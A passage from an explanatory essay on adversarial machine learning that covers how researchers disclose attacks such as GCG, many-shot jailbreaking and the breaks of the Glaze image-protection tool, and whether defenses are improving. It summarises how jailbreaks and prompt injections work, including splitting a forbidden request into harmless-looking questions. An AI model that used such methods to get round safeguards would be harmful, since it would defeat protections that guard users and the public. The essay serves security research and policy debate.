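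The effort an attack takes may also explain why attack libraries have had little appeal for criminals. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that most of that effort goes into building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common trace, rather than into calculating an adversarial example. A library such as ART does the calculation, but the attacker still has to build the tool.

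Published attack code also tends to target research models. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defenses from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that 51% released their code. Only 20% included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 63% used images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) also describes a gap between the threats academics study and how organizations use AI.

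*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument that gradient-based attacks are impractical against network intrusion detection systems because outsiders can't see the model or send it test queries. The paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients, so it isn't independent evidence for that claim.

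Recent breaches also involved simpler methods. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 32% of cases and by deceiving people over the telephone in 11%, according to Kutscher. Some attackers used language models. QUIETVAULT, a password-stealing program, checked the victim's computer for an AI assistant and gave it prepared prompts to search for configuration files.

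Kutscher doesn't mention any attacker using a published library of machine learning attacks. But Mandiant investigates break-ins to company networks, and someone can copy a jailbreak to misuse a chatbot without breaking into a network. Reports like Kutscher's would therefore miss much of the misuse that published jailbreaks make easier.

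## How researchers disclose attack code

Researchers with a working attack have to decide whom to warn, how long to wait and how much to publish. In software security, researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the affected developer first and publish after an agreed delay, often 90 days. Machine learning researchers have borrowed this practice, although there is often no complete fix to wait for.

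### The dispute over GPT-2

The borrowing became controversial in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text, but it withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using an older name for coordinated disclosure.

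OpenAI knew that others could reproduce GPT-2, but it expected that withholding the full model would limit how many organizations did so at first and give researchers time to discuss the consequences. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security. It also published a large collection of GPT-2's output so that others could study how to detect it. After six months, OpenAI said in an update that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of an earlier version gave it reason not to. The staged release took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

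*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

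Critics also used arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students at Brown University who rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. Gokaslan pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosure. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected to the delay, arguing that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that researchers needed access to guard against them.

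The comparison with software was loose, since GPT-2 was a tool people might misuse, not a product with a flaw that a vendor could patch. Waiting could still give people time to build detectors and look for early misuse, but nothing in particular marked when the wait should end.

Withholding code or a model also works only if it stays secret. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's servers before releasing the model itself. Someone leaked the model 12 days later.

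### What researchers told developers

An attack on a particular model does have a developer to warn. The table compares four attacks on language models.

| Attack | Who received notice | How long before | What researchers released | What developers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, 2023 | Companies running the closed models | Not stated | Paper, code and AdvBench | The published examples, but not the method |
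| Training-data extraction, 2023 | OpenAI | 90 days | Paper describing the attack | The particular prompt, but not the memorized text |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, 2024 | Rival developers and some academics | Not stated | Paper describing the attack | Anthropic added a partial safeguard |
| *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025 | Companies whose models the contest used | Not stated | Paper with methods and sample attacks | No fixes reported |

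Zou and colleagues warned the companies before releasing the GCG attack in July 2023. They argued for publishing it in full because it was simple, similar methods already existed and any determined team could find it. The last two reasons were only partly reassuring. GCG was much stronger than AutoPrompt, an earlier method, on the harder tests, so its release gave attackers something new.

The companies could do little with the warning. They blocked the attack strings in the paper, but anyone with the code could generate new ones. If Zou and colleagues had published only the strings, blocking them would have been more useful, but other researchers would have had to rebuild GCG to test a defense properly.

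A team that included Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini found a prompt that made ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, following the 90-day timetable used for disclosing software vulnerabilities. ChatGPT later began to refuse the prompt, but the model had still memorized the text, and a different prompt might extract it. The researchers distinguished between blocking an exploit and fixing the weakness behind it.

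Anthropic briefed other developers about many-shot jailbreaking before publishing the method in April 2024. The attack exploits models' ability to read very long inputs. Competitors' models had this ability too, so fixing only Anthropic's own model would have left most users exposed. In one test, screening and modifying inputs cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, whereas retraining the model only increased the input length the attack needed. The briefing gave competitors a chance to add similar screening before attackers read about the method.

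Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that people could misuse their automated attacks but wrote that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous", because developers would go on deploying defenses that only looked robust. They told the companies whose models they used in their contest for human attackers about its purpose and scope, which is different from reporting a flaw. Their ethics statement doesn't mention warning the designers of the 12 defenses they attacked.

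In the same statement, the researchers call publishing their methods "necessary", yet they held back the code for their search. The argument about false confidence applies equally to the code, because a defender who can't run the attack is more likely to rely on old prompts.

When researchers privately warn a defense's designers about an attack, the designers can look for mistakes in it, withdraw their claims or try to patch the defense. In 2024 Carlini found a bug in the tests of Sabre, a defense for image classifiers accepted at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. Changing one line of the test code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) recounts that the designers responded to the warning by proposing a new component. Changing one more line defeated that version too, as described in *fixing 1 line of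 code breaks Sabre* (Carlini, 2024). After Carlini's paper appeared online, the designers altered the defense again, and removing one line from the test again reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

Each repair to Sabre dealt with the latest attack, so waiting for a final version of the defense could have delayed publication of the attacks indefinitely. Publishing early carried little risk because Sabre was an academic defense, not a widely used product.

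### Tools that protect artists' images

Researchers who broke Glaze faced a harder decision because many artists were relying on it. Glaze, developed at the University of Chicago, is meant to stop AI image generators from copying an artist's style. A copyist can train an existing generator further on a few of the artist's pictures, which is called fine-tuning. Glaze makes small changes to the pictures to mislead that training. The idea comes from adversarial examples, but here the artist alters the picture and the copyist tries to undo the changes.

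In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists. Their most successful method first added random noise to the pictures and then had an AI upscaler redraw them.

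People then compared the resulting images with images from a generator trained on unprotected pictures. For each artist, five people judged each of ten pairs. The copyist's score was the percentage of these 50 judgments that favored the image based on protected pictures. A score of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a score near zero means it worked very well.

The median score was above 40% for all three tools. Even when the researchers didn't try to remove Glaze's changes, the score was about 30%, while the original tests of Glaze implied at most 10%. The difference probably came from small changes in the fine-tuning program, which an artist can't control. The judges were paid online workers, because most artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses. Artists might have noticed more differences, but ordinary buyers' opinions also affect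 an artist's income.

Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools about the attack before publishing, though they don't say how long before. They also released their code. The Glaze team thanked them for the warning and issued version 2.1, which it said gave more protection against the attack. By September 2026 the Glaze website offered version 2.2, but it still described 2.1 as the version changed in response to the attack.

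Glaze's developers first tested their own version of the attack, then received the original code and found that it produced better-looking images. If they had relied on their own version, they would have underestimated the attack. Glaze's developers were unable to share its code, so Hönig and colleagues had to test the finished application.

Version 2.1 couldn't protect pictures that people had already downloaded. An artist can replace a picture online, but a copyist may have kept the old file or find it in an internet archive. Users of ordinary software can patch their own computers, but here the vulnerable copy belongs to someone who has no reason to update it. Releasing the attack therefore left artists with no technical way to protect those pictures.

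Hönig and colleagues published anyway, partly because their best methods used techniques older than the tools, so they believed that even low-skilled copyists could have defeated the protection from the start. They also thought that artists who trusted the tools might publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. The tools also slightly spoil the pictures, and an artist can't sensibly decide whether to accept that damage without knowing how weak the protection is.

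Glaze's developers objected mainly to the conclusion that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compared Glaze to antivirus programs and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. They argued that artists were already being harmed and that most understood they would have to update their protection. The attack removes some of the detail that makes a style distinctive, so it works less well on textured art than on smooth, flat colors. Elsewhere, the Glaze team says that laws and regulations may come too late to help artists.

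The comparison with antivirus software holds only for new pictures. An antivirus update protects the same computer from then on, but an updated Glaze can't change a file that someone else has already saved. Still, a tool that discourages most copyists for a year may be worth having, even if determined ones get past it.

The main question is how many copyists the tools were stopping. If copyists were already using the simple techniques, publishing the attack did artists little harm and gave them important information. If most copyists had never thought of those techniques, a ready-made program could have exposed many pictures that had been safe in practice. Neither side gives figures for this. The researchers could still have warned artists without giving everyone the code, by publishing their results and sharing the program with the toolmakers first. That would have given artists some time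 to decide what to leave online.

Researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio chose such a compromise for LightShed, a later attack that they introduced in 2025. They give out the code only by email, for research, to people who fill in a request form. LightShed detects and removes the changes that Glaze and a related tool, NightShade, make to pictures. It recognized pictures protected by NightShade with 99.98% accuracy. The two tools had more than 8.8 million downloads between them. In the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025), the team said that artists urgently needed stronger defenses.

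### Why a 90-day deadline fits poorly

A 90-day deadline gives a software vendor time to write a patch and a reason not to delay, but this assumes that the vendor can fix the flaw. If nobody knows how to remove a weakness from a machine learning model, the developer may respond to the deadline by blocking the known examples, but the model will be about as vulnerable on day 90 as it was on day one.

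If researchers waited for a complete fix, they would often never publish. Meanwhile, developers would keep building on defenses that don't work, which is the danger Nasr and colleagues describe. A more useful delay depends on what the people warned can do. The operator of a hosted model can block known prompts at once but may need several weeks to improve a filter and check that ordinary requests still get through. Neither job requires a complete fix, and further delay does little for the operator's users once both are done.

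Deadlines are also hard to apply when a flaw affects many models. The researcher has to find every affected developer, and some may have no contact for such reports. Each additional warning also makes a leak more likely. If 20 organizations receive a warning and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. But if the researcher warns only the largest companies, smaller ones learn of the attack at the same time as attackers do.

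Downloadable models make disclosure harder because their developers can't update other people's copies. If an attack works on both a hosted model and a downloadable one, the researcher may need to decide separately how to disclose it for each. For example, the researcher could give the hosted model's operator time to add a filter, then publish advice for people who run the downloadable model themselves.

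### Reporting systems and legal protection

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, meaning models used for many tasks. Researchers would file standardized reports and follow agreed rules while testing. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish people who followed those rules. A shared center would pass each report to every company that might be affected, so the researcher wouldn't have to find them all.

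The center is the part that deals most directly with attacks that work on several models. Its role resembles that of CERT/CC in software security. It could record which models an attack had been tested on and when each developer had responded, though it couldn't supply a fix where none existed.

Legal protection matters because testing often requires breaking a developer's terms of use. The developer may suspend a researcher's account, or the researcher may skip the test for fear of a lawsuit. In 2024 Longpre and many of the same colleagues called for two kinds of safe harbor: a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, and protection against losing their accounts.

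US law gives researchers only partial protection. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind companies, and it is unclear whether getting a chatbot to produce biased or dangerous text counts as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI trustworthiness research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the platforms' control over access, which an exemption wouldn't remove.

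### Bug bounties and conference rules

Bug bounties pay people to report flaws. When OpenAI started its program in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, partly because they aren't separate bugs that a developer can simply fix. Companies later began to pay for some jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat ChatGPT's safeguards on ten biological and chemical questions.

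OpenAI required participants in that program to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to defend when the answers could help someone make a weapon, but it also keeps other developers, whose models may share the weakness, from learning about it unless OpenAI tells them. To avoid this, a bounty's terms could let the company share reports with competitors or let the finder publish a general description later.

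Conferences can influence disclosure because researchers want their papers accepted. IEEE S&P, which accepted Sabre, usually considers 45 to 90 days' notice before publication sufficient and allows longer delays only in exceptional cases. It wrote this rule for flaws with an identifiable vendor, so the rule gives less guidance on an attack that affects every model of a certain type.

USENIX Security, where the LightShed team presented its work, has required authors since 2025 to discuss the ethics of their research. It also expects them to share code and data or justify not doing so. These requirements can conflict when the code is an attack, but authors have to explain their choice. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors to describe safeguards if they release models or data with a high risk of misuse. Such rules take effect when authors submit a paper, and many have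 already posted it online by then.

### What partial release can still achieve

Researchers can disclose part of their work by describing an attack without releasing its code, giving the code only to selected people, or releasing attacks they have already generated without the code that searches for them. University of Washington researchers released Grover, a 2019 model they built to generate fake news, in stages. They first published the code for building it and sent the larger trained versions to people who asked by email, then released those versions to everyone several months later.

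Each option helps different defenders. Stored attacks are only enough for a basic check of a filter. Sharing the search program by request lets established researchers test more thoroughly, but it may shut out independent testers and small companies, who have no university address to show they are genuine. It also means fewer people can find mistakes in an attack by reading its code, as Fort did with the attack that supposedly broke his defense.

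Practice in 2026 still varies widely. Jailbreak Foundry and SecPO released attack code, while large companies keep their full training methods private. Partial release gives defenders less time than it used to, because AI agents can often rebuild an attack from its paper. Withholding code for a few weeks can still help if the developer gets it immediately and uses the time to build and test a filter. If the developer isn't told, the delay mostly slows other defenders, since attackers need only one working copy.

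## How fast defenses have improved

Researchers now publish nearly 3,000 papers a year on adversarial machine learning, and experts often break a new defense within a year. The best models have become more resistant to attack, but more slowly than the research has grown. Image classifiers made most of their gains by 2020. Language models have become much harder to jailbreak mainly where developers have made a special effort. Attack code was available throughout this period, so these records don't directly show how much it contributed to the gains.

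### How many papers researchers publish

Nicholas Carlini kept a public list of papers on adversarial examples until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. A research group in Japan now continues it automatically, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The group trained its program on Carlini's choices, and the program added 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about 240 a month.

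These totals cover the whole field and are hard to split into attacks and defenses. The August 2026 entries in Waseda University's list include attacks on robots, defenses against poisoned training data, surveys and a theorem about how much data a robust learner needs. One paper covers both evading malware detectors and strengthening them. Another uses an attack method defensively, making adversarial changes to photographs to protect them from face-swapping software.

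The program also makes mistakes. In a test, it rated papers from Carlini's list above unlisted ones 99.8% of the time, but it includes any paper it rates at least 40% likely to belong. One of its August selections, rated 73%, is about firewalls that detect malicious database commands, which is ordinary web security.

Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, estimated that researchers had submitted 50 to 100 defenses to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, or 150 to 300 submissions in about a year. The number of distinct defenses was probably lower, since researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

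### How soon researchers break new defenses

The table gives publication dates for six well-known defenses and for an early break of each. There may be earlier breaks that attracted less attention.

| Defense | Published | Early break | Result of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | ICLR 2018 | 2018 | Robust accuracy fell from 50% to 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | ICLR 2020 | February 2020 | Robust accuracy fell to 0.16% on one model |
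| Sabre | IEEE S&P 2024 | 2024 | Robust accuracy fell to 0% |
| Multi-resolution self-ensemble | 2024 | November 2024 | Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% |
| Circuit Breakers | 2024 | 2024 | Attack succeeded every time |
| Meta SecAlign | 2025 | October 2025 | Attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% |

All six defenses failed in the same calendar year they were published. The true delays are somewhat longer for the conference papers, which often appear online months before the conference.

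The table includes only defenses that experts chose to attack, so it can't show how long a typical defense lasts. Suppose ten defenses come out in a year and experts break three of them within six months. The average time to a break would be less than six months, even though nobody had tested the other seven. Carlini co-authored at least four of the six attacks in the table, so how quickly researchers find flaws depends heavily on what a few people have time to study.

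Shared code has greatly increased the number of defenses that one team can test. Athalye and colleagues tested nine with custom attacks in 2018, while Croce and Hein tested 49 models with AutoAttack in 2020. Some defenses withstand such tests, as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training largely did.

Faster exposure didn't stop authors from repeating old mistakes. Carlini wrote the 2020 essay after breaking 13 defenses with Florian Tramèr and two other colleagues. He had expected defenses to have "undeniably" improved since 2018. Ten of the 13 papers included an attack designed for their defense, which Carlini considered a big improvement. But the defenses again failed largely because they made gradients hard to follow, even though their authors had argued at length that they had avoided this problem.

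Carlini thought authors had little reason to test thoroughly, because someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. There were also too few reviewers who could spot a weak test. In his essay, he urged conferences to accept modest defenses that work against limited attackers, instead of waiting for one that solves everything. He left open whether defenses were improving.

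### The CIFAR-10 record by year

The RobustBench leaderboard, which tests every entry with AutoAttack, is the best long-term record of real robustness. The table shows the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to each year. It uses the leaderboard's best known figure for each model, which may come from an attack stronger than AutoAttack. The last column excludes models trained on extra images, real or generated.

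| Year | Record, any training images | Gain in points | Record, no added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 | 53.1% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 | 57.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 0.7 | 57.7% |
| 2022 | 66.6% | 0 | 58.0% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 4.5 | 58.0% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 2.6 | 58.1% |

The record rose by 29.7 percentage points in six years, or about 4.9 a year. But 21.8 of those points came in the first two years, and the average gain since 2020 was about two points a year.

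*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that this leaderboard had 98 models in July 2026, none from after 2024. Perhaps nobody has beaten the record since then, or researchers have moved on to language models. The maintainers may also have stopped adding entries, as has happened with many attack libraries.

Bunzel reports a top score of 75.28%, which MeanSparse achieved under AutoAttack. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified an already robust network by replacing internal values close to their usual average with the average itself, so an attacker's small changes to those values have no effect. This makes the gradient zero at those values, which would have interfered with training, so they made the change afterwards. It also interferes with attacks. When testers worked around the zero gradient, the gain disappeared, so the original network holds the record in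 the table.

Robust models have also become more accurate on unaltered pictures. The 2018 model labeled 87.1% of them correctly and the 2024 record holder 93.7%, so the error rate has halved. The best ordinary models reach 99.5%. Part of that gap comes from better network designs, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust CIFAR-10 models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate. Bunzel argues that papers on defenses should report this loss of accuracy, which most of them leave out.

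### How much came from data and computing power

Most of the gain since 2020 depended on more training images. The record without added images rose by 13.1 points from 2018 to 2020 but by only one point in the next four years. By 2024 it was 15.6 points below the overall record. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of added images, because many models trained with them were also larger. Researchers may also have stopped pursuing records without extra images once they knew how much those images helped.

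Comparing entries from the same team gives a better idea of how much network size contributes. The team that set the 2020 record also entered a smaller network trained with extra images. It scored 62.8%, and the larger one scored 65.9%.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the 2024 record and studied how far this approach could go. They trained networks of different sizes on different numbers of generated images, then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

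L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. (The full version adjusts B and E for the quality of the generated images.) The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow, but E stays the same. The formula also implies diminishing returns. If β were 0.5, for example, developers would need four times as many images to halve the second term.

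Bartoldson and colleagues used such formulas to divide computing power between network size and training images. Using the same amount of computing power as an earlier model that scored 70.7%, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, and it scored 71.6%. They then increased both network size and the number of images and reached 73.7%. About one point of the three-point improvement therefore came from using computing power better, and about two came from using more of it. The record model's training included 300 million generated images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

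Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human performance. They estimate that reaching that level by scaling up further would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times as many as they used for the record model. Better training methods could reduce that number.

People don't score 100% either, because some attacks change what a picture seems to show. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model. Their average score on the full test would be 90.5%, assuming people would label all the other pictures correctly. With help from GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object.

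Without those 727 pictures, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap is about 17 points either way, so the invalid pictures lower the highest possible score but don't explain why models do worse than people. The comparison somewhat favors people, since the attack was designed to fool the network and not them.

### How hard it is to jailbreak newer models

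Language models have no comparable long-term record, so the best evidence is how much time or money skilled testers need to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the newer model. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works on many different harmful requests. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours.

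The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The 40-fold figure compares only two models and one kind of misuse, and the institute says the time needed to find a jailbreak is rising for "certain models and categories". According to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report draws on two years of testing, but that doesn't mean other models improved as much in that time.

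In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies says the testers needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. He attributes the improvement in defenses to developers' effort and investment, not to models becoming more capable.

Developers also differ widely in how well they protect their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In tests by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that some developers already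 use, so the weakest models could become safer without new research.

Time and cost are useful measures because a slow attack gives a company more chance to notice it. But they depend on the attacker as well as the model. If testers become more skilled, a constant time to jailbreak may hide an improvement in the defense. If they start using AI agents, the time may fall even though the model hasn't changed. And once someone has spent five hours finding a jailbreak, others may be able to copy it in minutes.

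### Whether research on language models is making progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Position*. They first released the paper in 2025 as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, then gave the 2026 ICML version a stronger title, which states that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress" on language models. They argue that researchers have not solved the problems of image classifiers after a decade, and have turned to problems that are harder to define, solve and measure.

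Attacks on language models have no natural limit like the one on pixel changes, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, which can produce misleading scores. For instance, a defense that blocks answers using a filter similar to the judge would score almost perfectly, even if both missed the same harmful answers.

Some attackers can also change the model itself. In 2024, researchers proposed downloadable models that would stay safe even if someone retrained them, and other researchers broke several of these defenses the same year. Companies update commercial models without notice, so nobody can repeat an old experiment on them exactly.

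Some researchers say the field only looks stuck because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues, who answer this and three other objections, agree that showing a serious real-world weakness is valuable even if nobody can define it precisely. For scientific progress, however, they recommend narrow problems with clear rules, since researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving broader ones.

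Others argue that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial examples, because a chatbot only has to avoid giving certain information, while an image classifier has to recognize guacamole and must not mistake a cat for it. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Some defenses monitor the inside of the model for signs of harmful behavior, but similar detectors for images failed against later attacks.

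A more practical objection is that developers don't need a perfectly robust model if they surround it with enough other protections. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users, but worry that complicated, secret systems are hard to test properly, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The reply is that this may be true of typical attacks, but resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved, and even rare failures will matter more as models become more capable.

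Their case for better-defined problems is stronger than the claim in their new title. If progress is hard to measure, it is also hard to show that there has been none. The UK institute's 40-fold increase was measured with experts looking for universal jailbreaks, so defenses have improved against skilled attackers as well as casual users. But those experts always succeeded eventually, which supports the claim about the worst case.

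Recent work on prompt injection supports Rando and colleagues' recommendation more than their pessimism. An attack's success is fairly easy to define there, because a program can check whether the agent took the attacker's action. SecPO's large gains on AgentDojo held up against an adaptive search. Automated attacks have also improved since Rando and colleagues wrote that people usually find better attacks. In one test, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers.

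Eykholt and colleagues agree that defenses have stalled but blame the way researchers test them. They looked at the 31 defenses against altered inputs in the ART library and found that every one either filters inputs or changes the model. None uses ordinary security measures, such as detecting when someone sends thousands of strange requests. If Eykholt and colleagues are right, the CIFAR-10 record may understate how well a carefully protected system would resist attack, though it would still fairly measure the model's robustness without that protection.

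### What open attack code contributed

To find out how much open attack code has helped, researchers would need to know how defenses would have developed without it. CleverHans came out in 2016, two years before the first entry in the CIFAR-10 record, so the whole record comes from a time when anyone could download attack code.

Some of the progress would probably have happened without open attack code. All the models that set records used adversarial training, which needs an attack such as PGD, but a competent programmer can implement PGD from the short formula in a paper. Researchers needed the published idea, and the code mostly saved them time and prevented mistakes.

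Open attack code matters more for shared tests. RobustBench can compare models because its maintainers run the same attack code on all of them. If each team had to write its own attacks, more teams would probably make mistakes like those in DEEPSEC, and overrated defenses such as bilateral adversarial training would keep their high scores longer.

The timing of the gains doesn't show that shared tests made models more robust. About three-quarters of the rise in the CIFAR-10 record came by the end of 2020, the year AutoAttack and RobustBench appeared. But progress usually slows once researchers have made the easiest improvements, and it might have slowed more without a reliable test. Researchers also had PGD code before 2020, so comparing the periods before and after that year doesn't compare closed code with open code.

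The UK institute's results on a single model are more informative. Developers and attackers had the same public attacks available for every kind of request, yet jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 30 times as long to find as others. The four developers in FAR.AI's study also had access to the same public research, and two of their models were easy to break. Open code alone doesn't produce a strong defense, but it may have helped the developers who made the effort, since they could use public attacks for training and testing.

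Other experiments vary access to code with tighter controls, but they measure attacks instead of defenses. In *Claudini*, AI agents built much stronger attacks when they had a library of 33 methods than when they had only one. Jailbreaks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt worked less well when rebuilt without the original code. Code would probably help defenders in similar ways, but neither experiment tested whether better attacks led to better defenses.

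Nasr and colleagues withheld their search code, and no public version appeared until Chen and colleagues released their rebuild a year later. This case comes closer to a test of how open attack code affects defenders. Other defense researchers might have started using the search sooner if the original code had been public. Nobody knows how much sooner, because Chen and colleagues divided that year between the rebuild and their defense, and the split is unknown.

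Some of the improvement also came from outside the field. Bartoldson and colleagues relied on image generators that other researchers had developed for different purposes. General progress in computer vision may help too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on pictures with masks, noise and style changes. Attack success rates were 13.4 percentage points lower on average for models with ten times as many parameters, and 3.2 points lower for those with ten times as much training data.

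Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly overlap. The alterations were much less targeted than PGD's, and a model that handles them well may still fail against an attack designed for that model. But the results show that some kinds of robustness can improve without attack code in training.

Even accurate counts of citations and forks can't establish whether releasing attack code speeds up defense research. A popular topic attracts both more attack code and more defenses, so the two can rise together without one causing the other. The counts also don't measure what researchers would have done without the code. Suppose 200 defense papers cite an attack program, 60 of the teams behind them ran it, and 20 of those teams improved their defense as a result. If 15 of the 20 would otherwise have written their own version of the attack and found the same weakness,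 releasing the code improved only five defenses.

A better study would compare similar attacks whose code was released at different times. Suppose one team publishes its attack code at once and another waits a year. During that year, the first attack's success rate against new defenses falls from 80% to 50%, and the second's falls from 80% to 60%. The extra ten-point fall would estimate the effect of early release, as long as the two rates would otherwise have fallen equally. That assumption is doubtful if researchers choose when to publish, because they may hold back the attacks that are hardest to stop.

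A conference could solve this problem by choosing code release dates at random for authors who agree to take part. Such a trial would have been easier to run a few years ago. AI agents can now rebuild many attacks from papers, so defenders might have working code soon after a paper appears, even if its official release is delayed.
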